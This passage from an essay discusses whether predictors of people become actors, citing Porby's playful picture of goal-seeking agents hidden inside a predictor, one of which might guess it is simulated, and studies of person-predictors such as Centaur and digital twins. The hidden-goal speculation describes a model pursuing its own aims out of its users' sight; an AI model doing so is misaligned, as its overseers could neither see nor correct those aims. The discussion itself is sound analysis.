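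Predicting an act is different from doing it if the program only writes reports about the designer. A program that prints "she would leave work and drive to the school" doesn't drive anywhere. But if it produces the emails she would write, and someone connects it to her email account, it will cancel meetings and call in favours just as she would.

Asking a broad predictor to play the designer doesn't avoid the problem, because the character comes with her preferences as well as her skill.

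Porby also imagines people inside a predictor, in a passage that is partly a joke. The input falls through a portal into a simulated world, where a messenger summons the hero Roshan. After fighting through a labyrinth for several years, Roshan brings back a scroll of 50,257 symbols, which becomes the predictor's output. Someone outside would see only text going in and a prediction coming out. Porby worries that so much space between input and output leaves room for all sorts of goals, and that a wizard in the labyrinth might guess the nature of his reality. Porby thinks ordinary language models have far less room.

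### How well can anyone copy a person now?

Researchers have built rough predictors of individual people, though nobody has a perfect one. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people at length and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered surveys as that person. They compared the model's answers with the person's own. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers had the participants answer again later and divided the model's accuracy by each participant's consistency.

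This is a fair way to judge the model, but the score isn't the share of answers it gets right. Suppose a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers the second time, and the model matches 60 of the 100. Its score is 60/80 = 75%, although its error rate is 40%. A company that wanted to use the model in her place would care about the error rate.

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model that they had trained further on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. It generally predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Critics replied that it could do things no person can, such as recalling extremely long strings of digits. Others removed the task descriptions and found that it often still predicted people's choices well, which suggests that it had partly learned patterns in the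 data. Centaur also mainly predicts how people behave in experiments, but a certificate for Tomas or the translator would have to be about that individual.

Research on *digital twins*, models meant to answer as particular people, has been less encouraging on this point. In a large set of studies from 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues found that the twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they were supposed to copy. A twin can match many of a person's answers just because most people give the same ones. If 90% of people say they would return a lost wallet, a twin that always says yes will be right nine times out of ten, even with no information about the person it copies.

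More accurate twins wouldn't help Ilio's argument. Suppose a twin of Nora, the hunger striker, predicts that she will refuse the soup, the bread and the biscuits, whatever the guard says to her. The more accurate the twin is, the more faithfully it reproduces a preference that doesn't depend on the input. An inaccurate twin might predict that she would accept the soup, but only because it was using the preferences of an average prisoner.
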